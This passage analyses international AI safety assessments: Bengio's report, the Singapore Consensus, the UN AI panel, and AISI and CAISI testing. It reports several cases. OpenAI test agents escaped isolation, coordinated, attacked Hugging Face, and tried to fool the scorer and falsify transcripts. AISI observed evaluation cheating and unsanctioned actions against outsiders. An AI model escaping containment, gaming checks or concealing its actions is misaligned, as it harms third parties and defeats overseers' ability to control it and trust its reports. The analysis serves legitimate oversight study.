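The reason is not public, and the Department of Commerce did not answer a journalist's request for comment. American officials may have disliked something in the text, or the government may have been withdrawing from international commitments in general. It left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026. Vice President JD Vance had told the Paris summit in February 2025 that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future (Axios, 2025). But the panel's membership list still included an American nominee that July, so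 hostility to talk of safety doesn't fully explain the timing.

The refusal did not affect the text's legal status, because no government approves the text. It matters more for the report's claim to be a shared account. The 2025 edition attributes 56% of the notable general-purpose models of 2023 to the United States, and American companies kept reviewing drafts in 2026 after their government dropped out. Bengio said that it is better to have more consensus around the world on understanding AI.

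This is also the most serious known disagreement in the report's history, but the 2026 edition does not mention it. The country is missing from an alphabetical list, with no footnote or explanation. A government in the IPCC can block text it objects to, but one that remains dissatisfied with Bengio's text can only accept it or take its name off. That protects the wording from a single powerful state but makes it easier for the state to leave.

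### Whether the chair's opinions shape the report

Bengio is one of the best-known advocates of taking catastrophic AI risk seriously, and he also co-chairs the UN Panel. The two assessments that governments are most likely to consult therefore share a leader, and anything he overlooks may be missing from both. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, disagrees and has called fears of an existential threat nonsense. Hinton is a senior adviser to the report, but LeCun isn't listed as a contributor to either full edition.

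Bengio also has his own research programme through LawZero, a non-profit he founded in 2025 to try to build AI systems that make predictions without acting as agents. The 2026 report's section on loss of control lists this approach among many possible remedies. It probably belongs there, but a journal editor with a stake in a method would normally let someone else decide whether to include it.

Sceptics took part in both full editions, as the report's defenders usually reply. Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser to both, and Sayash Kapoor was in both writing groups. Princeton publicised their involvement in Ali's article *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*. Ali calls it a "U.K. government report", though Bengio's team would not describe it that way. The two researchers' participation is some evidence that the report is not propaganda, because both made their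 names by criticising exaggerated claims about AI and would lose credibility by supporting such claims. But neither full edition shows who wrote which passage, so readers can't tell whether Narayanan and Kapoor shaped the one on loss of control.

A second reply is that the writers had full discretion over the content. This answers the suspicion that governments or companies dictated the text, but not a suspicion about the chair, because he led the writers.

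The text is better evidence of whether Bengio used the report to promote his own view. If he had, one would expect the sceptical position to fade over successive editions, but it gained reasons and citations in 2026, and all three documents state that the systems of their day could not cause a loss of control. Some changes did favour his view, such as the greater prominence of extinction and the disappearance of the word "low". The choice of emerging risks as the subject also suits someone with his concerns. If he did influence the report, he seems to have done so more through what it covers than through false or one-sided statements. A panel that reviews drafts for accuracy would have trouble correcting a problem of coverage, and both of Seoighe's objections were of this kind.

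### Agreement on research priorities in Singapore

Another international group, which included some of the same people, tried to agree on a narrower subject. On 26 April 2025, more than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss which problems AI safety researchers should work on. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a synthesis of "points of broad consensus". It covers only technical research, not policy research.

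A planning committee of eight wrote a consultation draft. Half of them had also worked on the first full edition of Bengio's report. The committee based the draft on that report and on research agendas from bodies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. All participants received the draft and commented in writing and in person over several rounds. The final text sorts the research into three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment.

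Song and colleagues argue that even competitors have reasons to cooperate on some AI safety work. They compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share information on aviation safety because a crash hurts the whole industry. Developers might likewise share methods for evaluating risks, since these methods give little competitive advantage and nobody gains from an accident.

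The narrower scope probably did make agreement easier. Somebody who thinks loss of control is implausible can still support research into how to measure the risk, and may even want it more than others do, hoping it will settle the argument. The three camps in the 2025 edition of Bengio's report could all have signed the same research agenda without changing their minds. A list of topics is also easy to extend, because participants have little reason to object to adding a topic that someone else wants. Song and colleagues tried to include suggestions from researchers in academia, industry and civil society. They also avoided arguments over terms by stating that their definitions only explain their own usage and are not meant to be better than anyone else's.

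The participants in Singapore had chosen to attend a conference on AI safety and spoke for themselves, whereas governments nominate the members of Bengio's panel. Song and colleagues describe no way to record dissent, and they list people as contributors for attending and giving feedback. So "broad consensus" is the organisers' own summary of the discussion.

A second meeting, in May 2026, had a wider scope. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) added a fourth area, the resilience of society when prevention fails. They also published a companion report with ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure that people can interrupt it. They insist that the consensus is not a policy document, but they call for stronger incentives and accountability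 so that developers adopt the best safety practices. Even so, they report a "high level of expert agreement" among more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

The search for agreement also did not reduce the Singapore text of July to the weakest wording that every contributor could accept. In February 2026, Bengio's other team had found early signs of the capabilities that could enable a loss of control. The Singapore text describes capabilities and behaviours that undermine control as "a major challenge to safety testing in practice" and as early warnings of loss-of-control scenarios. Five months of new evidence may account for the stronger language.

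Employees of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei contributed to the 2026 Singapore meeting, whereas no Chinese developer reviewed that year's International AI Safety Report. Zhipu had reviewed the 2025 edition. American companies took part in both Singapore meetings, but neither contributor list lists anyone as affiliated with a US federal agency.

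## The United Nations scientific panel on AI and its study of one incident

Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report and other countries chose to take part, whereas the UN Panel has its mandate from the United Nations General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a seat. The Assembly established the panel through *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (A/RES/79/325), a four-page resolution of 26 August 2025. The resolution limits the panel's remit to non-military uses of AI. It asks the panel to synthesise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts in one summary report a year, and lets it add thematic briefs whenever it considers them necessary.

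### Who chooses the members and who approves the text

Under the resolution, the Secretary-General proposes 40 members after an open call with published criteria, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to the Inquirer. The 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. They elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The first co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

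Candidates must disclose every financial, professional or personal interest that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep doing so after their appointment. But the resolution doesn't require anyone to publish these disclosures, and the panel's first report lists members by name and country without their employers. Readers of its passages on market concentration can't tell from the report whether any of its authors work for an AI company.

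Neither governments nor the UN approve the panel's texts, which gives the panel more freedom than the IPCC. The co-chairs join a discussion with the Assembly up to twice a year, and the panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and other parties, but neither body votes on the wording.

States have slower ways to influence the panel. The Assembly will choose the next set of members and may reconsider the panel's terms of reference in the session that starts in September 2027. The Assembly also told the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources", which leaves it dependent on donors. In the preliminary report, the secretariat thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, and says the panel could not have done its work without them.

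### The American objection

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. The United States was willing to oppose a text alone, since it cast the only vote against another one at the same meeting, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. But it did not force a vote on the panel until February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the members.

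The United States requested a recorded vote on the appointment of the panel's experts, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The vote was 117 in favour and two against (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The remaining 72 states did not vote. The United Nations reported that Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, regretted the call for a vote.

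The American representative said that the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained that the selection of panel members was not transparent. The first objection is weak because the panel has no authority over AI and can only publish. The second is stronger because, although the criteria had to be public, the resolution did not require the Secretary-General to explain why these 40 people were better than the other 2,600.

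The vote also shows how the panel's authority differs from that of Bengio's other report, the *International AI Safety Report*. The United States could take its name off that report because countries nominate people to its advisory panel. It can't do the same with the UN Panel, where two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, still serve in a personal capacity. No single government could end the UN Panel by losing interest, whereas Britain might end the safety report that way because it supplies most of the staff. The UN mandate gives the panel a better claim to speak to every country, but it doesn't make the findings more accurate.

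### A report in three months

The members first met in March 2026 and published their preliminary report on 1 July. They met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. Three people from the United Nations University helped with drafting and answered to the panel on content, and nine rapporteurs came from UN agencies and departments.

The United Nations report mentions no outside reviewers. It describes itself as a foundation for wider consultation with external experts, which was to follow publication. By contrast, outsiders commented on drafts of the International AI Safety Report. The UN Panel's 40 authors came from many disciplines and could check one another's work, but they were all responsible for the text.

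The report covers seven domains: AI science; applications in science, health, education and farming; the economy; security and the environment; human rights and democracy; culture, autonomy and child safety; and governance. Ressa summed up the findings in The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026): "The pace is not slowing; the power is concentrating; and control is not guaranteed."

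The panel reports that the United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. It finds that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. It also covers most of the subjects that Bengio and colleagues dropped in February, such as bias, privacy and the environment. In one example, machine translation involving Tigrinya, a language with 7 to 9 million speakers in Eritrea and Ethiopia, turned a sentence about intravenous antibiotics into one about intravenous insecticides.

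The panel's report cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report for several important points, including the evidence dilemma and the claim that assurance of safety largely depends on developers' goodwill. Agreement between the two reports is therefore not always independent confirmation.

The text shows signs of haste. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where they presumably meant "unanimous". According to the executive summary, over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. The economics chapter gives the figure as roughly 60%, uses 1940 as the baseline, and limits the claim to the United States. An outside reader would probably have caught both problems.

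The panel's weak inference about jobs is a more serious problem. The panel cites a relative fall of about 15% in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and near-zero effects in Denmark. It takes this contrast as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may be true, but the panel gives no age limit for the Danish figure, so the studies may have measured different things. The panel later lists labour-market effects among the subjects on which research allows no clear conclusion.

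### How the panel marks disagreement

The panel says its mandate is to document scientific disagreements as well as consensus. It does this best in economics, where it presents forecasts ranging from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a scenario in which output rises tenfold while real wages fall sharply. According to a footnote, the experts in one large survey disagreed much more about how the economy would absorb AI than about how fast AI would advance. The report ends with a list of seven areas where the evidence is too thin for confident conclusions.

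Loss of control is not on that list. The panel also doesn't mention the experts who find such scenarios implausible, although Bengio's other team had set out those experts' reasons five months earlier. The UN report has no dissenting notes and no fixed scale of probability words, so readers can't tell which findings divided the members.

Ressa told reporters that the panel had required a broad scientific consensus before including a finding. This requirement keeps out fringe claims, but it can also remove evidence of a dispute. The panel also applied it unevenly. One chapter opens by describing the field as advancing towards, "ultimately, self-improving systems", without giving a date or probability.

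The panel is also not meant to prescribe policy, but several passages do. It writes that AI agents are a change that "demands action" and that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems. It calls a UN-based platform a promising option for talks between developers, governments and scientists, and suggests a fund proposed by the Secretary-General may help poorer countries. Both ideas may be good, but a panel whose secretariat is inside the UN should be especially careful about recommending UN institutions.

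### The reception in Geneva

Secretary-General António Guterres used the launch to urge governments to act. UN News (2026) quotes his message as "do not wait", a recommendation the panel itself could not have made.

The first Global Dialogue followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Delegations had five days to read the *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Before the meeting, its web page offered the full text only in English and French. The summary was available in all six official UN languages.

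Under the resolution, the Dialogue's outcome is a summary by its co-chairs, so governments did not have to accept or reject any finding. Guterres's enthusiasm is therefore weak evidence of what they thought of the report. For the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, the co-chairs must consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. The panel's next annual report is due for that meeting, and governments will then have more reason to dispute its contents.

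### What happened at Hugging Face

The panel's first thematic brief, dated 21 September 2026, studies a single incident. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

OpenAI was running the agents through ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws by itself. According to *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a policy memo from the think tank IAPS, OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards to measure their full abilities and had confined them to an environment with tightly restricted access to other systems. The agents found a way out and attacked Hugging Face over the internet. Two models took part. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the main driver was an unreleased internal research model. Agents also gained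 administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure.

The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents put their own task at risk by running experiments to produce information for the others. No human directed the individual steps.

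### What records the panel had

According to its web page for the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI drew on both companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research. The facts about the incident therefore came from the two companies involved and from investigators to whom OpenAI had given access.

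METR is open about the limits of its work. Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days in total at OpenAI. They took no payment but used free computing credits they valued at about $400,000. Nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. Their work did not cover earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, or the company's plans to fix the problems.

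The brief covers May to July, so for much of this period the panel had to rely on OpenAI's own account. This matters most for the brief's claims about training, which are its most general. Axios reports that OpenAI found evidence that its training may have contributed to the incident. This admission is somewhat more credible because it goes against OpenAI's interest, but no outsider had checked it with the access METR had to the week of the attack.

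The accounts also differ on what the agents were trying to do. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it or tamper with it. A report by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes them as looking for the test's answers and obtaining partial answers to a different test. Both aims count as cheating, but METR's version would be more worrying because an agent that learns to corrupt the scorer could cheat on every task rather than just one.

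### Three conditions, or poor security

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made its main claim in a press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). In it, Bengio said researchers had long warned that loss of control could follow from a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. In this incident all three were present "in a real system, not a laboratory".

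A passage from the panel's brief, quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, explains why the goal matters most to the panel. Making a system more competent usually helps if it fails because it lacks knowledge, but makes the problem worse if the system is already capable and pursues a goal that conflicts with what its users want. The panel puts the incident in the second category because the agents worked together towards an aim that OpenAI had not given them and tried to hide the evidence.

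Security professionals gave a more ordinary explanation. iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise* describes a Cloud Security Alliance report to which nearly 700 chief information security officers contributed. They found that the agents were brilliant in places but also repeated steps that had already worked, issued pointless commands and left encryption keys behind. OpenAI did not notice the attack for a week. The security officers suggested that fears of an all-powerful superintelligence were somewhat overblown for now, and advised companies to test whether such systems are isolated instead of assuming that they are.

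The panel accepts much of this. According to its press release, the "default interpretation" is that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked", and the brief lists failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. The main disagreement is over how much the rest of the incident matters.

Poor isolation explains why the agents could get out, but not why they tried or why hundreds of them joined in, so the panel has the better argument on this point. The agents' clumsiness doesn't rebut that argument either, because it concerns their skill, not their aims, and the security officers themselves warn that better models may not make the same mistakes.

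However, two of the three conditions, ability and opportunity, are present whenever an agent succeeds in doing something forbidden, so the conditions are less informative than they sound. Bengio's contrast with a laboratory is only half right, because although the victim was a real company, the agents were in a test with reduced safeguards, and their task was to break into things. The evidence of concealment is also limited. METR found that the agents had looked for ways to falsify their transcripts because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had solved the task. They meant to deceive an automated scorer, which does not by itself show that they would deceive the people in charge.

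The panel separates what happened from what might follow. It gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but says this uncertainty is not evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. It makes no recommendations, though it reviews how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle similar risks.

Its definition of loss of control, however, covers any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The 2026 International AI Safety Report uses the term only if regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. An attack that nobody at OpenAI noticed for a week might meet the first definition, but it clearly fails the second because people stopped it. An official who reads both reports could easily conclude that the danger had grown since February, even though part of the apparent change comes from the different definitions.

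### Publication after two months

The panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version" exactly two months after OpenAI acknowledged its part in the attack. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* traces how Hugging Face's account changed during July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the two long reports that came out in August.

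| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 July | OpenAI starts the test runs from which the attack grew |
| 11 July | Date of the attack in Hugging Face's report |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes a first notice |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes a technical reconstruction, and later corrects the duration of the attack and its description of the datasets |
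| 30 July | Hugging Face corrects what it had attributed to a third party |
| 5 August | OpenAI describes the agents' message board at a security conference |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research a 91-page analysis |
| 21 September | The UN Panel publishes its brief |

By waiting until September, the panel avoided several errors that a brief written in July would have repeated. It could also use METR's analysis, which had improved during the summer. After METR complained that its data were incomplete, OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them a fuller set of transcripts. The panel then had less than four weeks with the most complete records.

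Publishing quickly made the brief available while world leaders were gathering in New York for the General Assembly, in the same week that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was due to brief the Security Council. A carefully reviewed brief in the spring of 2027 would have come too late for these meetings. The panel also promised to post updated versions and keep the earlier ones available, so mistakes are easier to correct than in a printed annual report.

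But newspapers don't reissue their articles when a UN web page changes. The press release repeated a long sentence within one quotation, and both Common Dreams and the Hindustan Times, in *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, printed it twice. That error is harmless, but others would have spread the same way. The panel suggested only that AI safety "may be becoming" a question of collective security and not just of how companies run themselves, but the Hindustan Times wrote that governments must now accept this. It also opened its article by reporting that the UN had called for a comprehensive review of AI technology, although the brief contains no recommendations.

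Publishing quickly was reasonable for the account of the incident, since the main records were already public and readers could compare them. It is harder to defend for the press release's broad claims that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling" and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. Those claims concern a whole field of research and would have been just as useful a few months later, after outside specialists in training and security had read them.

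### What one incident can establish

A single case can refute the claim that something doesn't happen outside staged experiments. In February 2026, sceptics could point out that most evidence on loss of control came from scenarios researchers had designed to provoke bad behaviour. ExploitGym was not designed to test whether agents would organise an attack on another company. After July, sceptics have to argue that such events will be rare or easy to contain.

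The incident can't show how rare such attacks are. Estimating a rate would require knowing how many agents, at OpenAI and elsewhere, took comparable tests without attacking anyone. Statistically, the 1,200 agents are closer to one observation than to 1,200, because they were reading one another's messages and a few may have persuaded the rest.

The case also cannot separate the effect of training from that of the reduced safeguards, which would require comparing, for example, models with different training in the same environment. Bengio's warning about training methods depends on his remark that this was "not an isolated observation" of misaligned goals, so the warning is only as strong as the other research the panel cites.

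The panel points out that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. Aviation dealt with the same problem by collecting reports of accidents and near misses from many airlines. A similar record for AI agents would have to include tests where the isolation held, or where agents could have escaped but didn't try.

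## Reports based on governments' own tests of AI models

Government testing institutes produce their own evidence, whereas the UN Panel had to rely on other people's records of the Hugging Face attack. The best-known institutes are Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose staff also organise the International AI Safety Report, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports that CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and has about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's budget.

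In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the British government argued that only governments could run national security evaluations, because these require very sensitive knowledge. A university can test whether a chatbot answers chemistry questions, but it usually doesn't know which answers would help someone build a weapon.

### From access to publication

AISI gets access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements with developers. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) describes agreements between the British government and Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that include commitments to work with AISI. It also describes a research partnership with Google DeepMind that allows shared data and joint publications. Beaumont, then AISI's director, reported that its staff had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of 2025. Developers sometimes supply a version of a model with its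 safeguards switched off so that testers can see its full abilities.

AISI's staff then design the tests. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that they test cybersecurity with 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. They also use several *cyber ranges*, which are simulated computer networks that a model must break into. Short tasks are easy to score and repeat, so they are good for tracking trends. A range is closer to a real attack because the model must carry out many steps in a row, and a mistake at one step can ruin the rest. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-level short tasks but completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company in only 2 of 10 attempts.

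The testers run each model several times, because it can succeed once and fail the next time. They also have to decide how much work it may do on each attempt, and its score depends on that limit. In April 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) for each attempt on its ranges, and performance was still improving at that limit. AISI later found that raising such limits changes the difficulty of the tasks that agents can solve and how fast the field appears to progress.

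Models can also distort the results. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which could make a model look more capable than it is. Three months earlier, an agent in one of AISI's isolated test environments had identified the institute and one of its human operators. Testers therefore need to read the records of what a model did as well as its scores.

Testing can also harm outsiders. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber challenge that AISI staff ran 122 times in July 2026 with access to the live internet. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work around the start of October, after tightening internet access and starting to monitor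 runs in real time.

Finally, the institute reviews its results internally and decides what to publish. It doesn't need agreement from a panel of countries or companies, which saves months and lets it state results plainly. But it also doesn't have to satisfy outsiders about its methods, and it can withhold results. Until December 2025, AISI shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The public therefore sees only some of the results and can't tell whether the rest would change the overall conclusions.

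### Two years of tests in one report

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, was its first public attempt to combine two years of tests. The government department that runs AISI promised a regular publication, but AISI had not issued a second edition by late November 2026. The main figures appear in DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the department's press release:

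| Area | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Apprentice-level cyber tasks** | Under 9% success in 2023 | Around 50% |
| **Expert-level cyber tasks** | None completed | First completion by any model |
| **Software tasks that take an hour** | Under 5% success two years earlier | Over 40% |
| **Time to find a universal jailbreak** | Minutes | Several hours for a later generation of models |

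A universal jailbreak is a general method of getting round a model's safety rules. The extra hours needed to find one show that the protections improved, but AISI's testers still found some way round the safeguards of every system they tested.

The report also estimated that the length of some cyber tasks that models could complete alone was doubling roughly every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, AISI's estimate of the doubling time had fallen to under five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. That means more than fivefold growth a year, and the strongest models since then have improved even faster. A reader who relied on the December figure would have badly underestimated the next year's progress, even though AISI had measured the earlier trend itself and had no committee to slow it down.

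AISI can run the same tests on successive models, which makes trends in its results easier to interpret than comparisons between papers that used different tests. But if the tasks are unrepresentative, every result has the same flaw. Bengio and colleagues could at least compare measurements from different research groups.

DSIT wrote that the report was not intended to recommend policies. But it presented the findings favourably in its press release, saying that "huge strides are being made" on safeguards in the same sentence in which it admitted that all of them could be bypassed. The government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* lists informing policy and guiding collaboration with developers among the report's uses. These are reasonable aims, but a department that wants both safety and investment has a reason to present the two as compatible.

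### The December 2026 test on Zero Energy

AISI's hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the range is meant to test whether models can find and exploit a route through a network when its designers did not plant one. The American security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security architecture.

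Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the fullest outside account of the set-up. The company has three separately administered groups of Windows systems, for corporate work, management and research. Its defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic and a dedicated workstation for administrators. Each model started on a separate machine with access to the network but no login credentials. It had to recover the scrambled form of the password for the research group's main administrator account, which would give it control of that group's systems. AISI told the models only this goal.

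| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6.2 Astra** | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | None | – | – |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in twelve runs don't prove that a model always succeeds. If the runs were independent, the 95% lower bound on the true success rate is 0.05^(1/12), or about 78%. That is still far better than a model that never succeeded.

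The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours. This may have been its fastest run, since the median time was three times as long.

AISI disclosed a setup error that made the test easier. A misconfigured router let the models fake connections that appeared to come from inside the network. They could then reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. AISI described this as an unintended start from "assumed compromise", where the attacker already has a foothold. The test is therefore good evidence of what the models can do inside a network like this one, but weak evidence that they could break into it. AISI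 plans to test both starting positions separately in the next version.

Other conditions also matter:

- The developer's cyber safeguards were off, and so was the internet connection.
- Automated protection ran on the machines, but no human or AI team responded to the attack.
- A Windows feature that protects login credentials was off because it worked badly in the simulation.
- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
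- The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or old equipment.

Most of these conditions helped the attacker, but the lack of old equipment probably made the network harder to attack than many real ones. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, told organisations that it might be more secure than many live networks. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also quotes his warning that the results don't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

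AISI called its results a conservative estimate, "a floor, not a ceiling". That description suits the models' general abilities better than their success rate on this range. Larger budgets, better software around the model or a human helper could improve performance, but the success rate can't rise above 100% and might fall once AISI corrects the router. An outside panel would probably have asked AISI to distinguish the two more clearly, and might also have spent weeks negotiating over a phrase whose limits AISI had already explained in its caveats.

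### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI published its best-known evaluation, of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, at the end of September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks covering performance, cost, security and censorship. When the testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate narratives favoured by the Chinese Communist Party about four times as often as the American models did.

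The main objection is that CAISI chose comparisons that served American policy. Anyone can download the weights of DeepSeek's models, whereas most of the American models in the comparison were closed, with their makers controlling how people use them. Part of the security gap may reflect this difference rather than one between China and America. CAISI also tested for Chinese official narratives but not for American ones.

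CAISI could fairly reply to the first point that its comparison included gpt-oss, which people can also download, and that customers do choose between DeepSeek and closed American products. A company that wants to know which is safer needs that comparison, whatever the reason for the difference.

Two months before CAISI published its results, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan had assigned it to evaluate Chinese models for alignment with Communist Party talking points. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then presented the results as evidence that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. This doesn't make the 94% figure wrong, but it does mean that a politician had a say in which questions CAISI asked, so readers should be careful about drawing conclusions from the ones it didn't ask.

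In July 2026, CAISI and AISI jointly assessed the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models. That same summer, AISI found that two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months that it had measured through most of 2025. Chinese models can be behind and still be catching up, so a sponsor can choose which finding to put in the headline. Including a second country's institute gives some protection against poor measurement, but less against a shared interest in a particular comparison.

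### A letter that relies on developers' figures

In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), briefed the prime minister on AI systems that help to build their successors. AISI's own tests can't settle the question the directors addressed. The letter is dated 29 November, and AISI published it the next day at Burnham's request, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

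AISI's *Technical primer*, published with the letter, explains how AI could speed up its own development. Developers delegate research to AI agents, which write code and run experiments. If the resulting models are better at research, they can speed up work on the next ones. In the extreme case, called *recursive self-improvement*, the process no longer needs human intervention. AISI worries that new capabilities could arrive faster than people can measure them and develop safeguards.

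De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that, on the current course, AI capabilities could outpace the ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

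The evidence combined AISI's three years of research with data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent organisations. According to the Russian business site Inc. Russia, Claude did most of the work on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The site also reports that the average OpenAI researcher directed agents that did the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour days of work each day, up from about half a day at the start of the year.

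Anthropic's 26% is the share of tasks led by Claude, not a measure of speed. Anthropic counts a task as led by Claude if the model can complete most of it from a high-level instruction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). If all tasks took equally long, people did them one after another, and Claude finished its 26% instantly, research would go only 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. The real effect could be larger because AI also helps with most of the other tasks, or smaller because someone has to check the work. OpenAI's figure measures the volume of agent work, and six days of agent work may not accomplish as much as six days of a researcher's work.

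The directors acknowledged that many of their figures came from developers' internal estimates, and that shortages of computing power or data could slow progress. Developers have conflicting incentives, because a high figure may impress investors but also strengthens the case for regulation. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents its numbers partly as information for a public debate about slowing down, which the company's chief executive supports.

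METR provided a partial outside check. It found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from AI's contribution to research. But Anthropic redacted the published report, and on 4 December it refused to give a parliamentary committee the full version. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, conceded in a letter to the committee's chair that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

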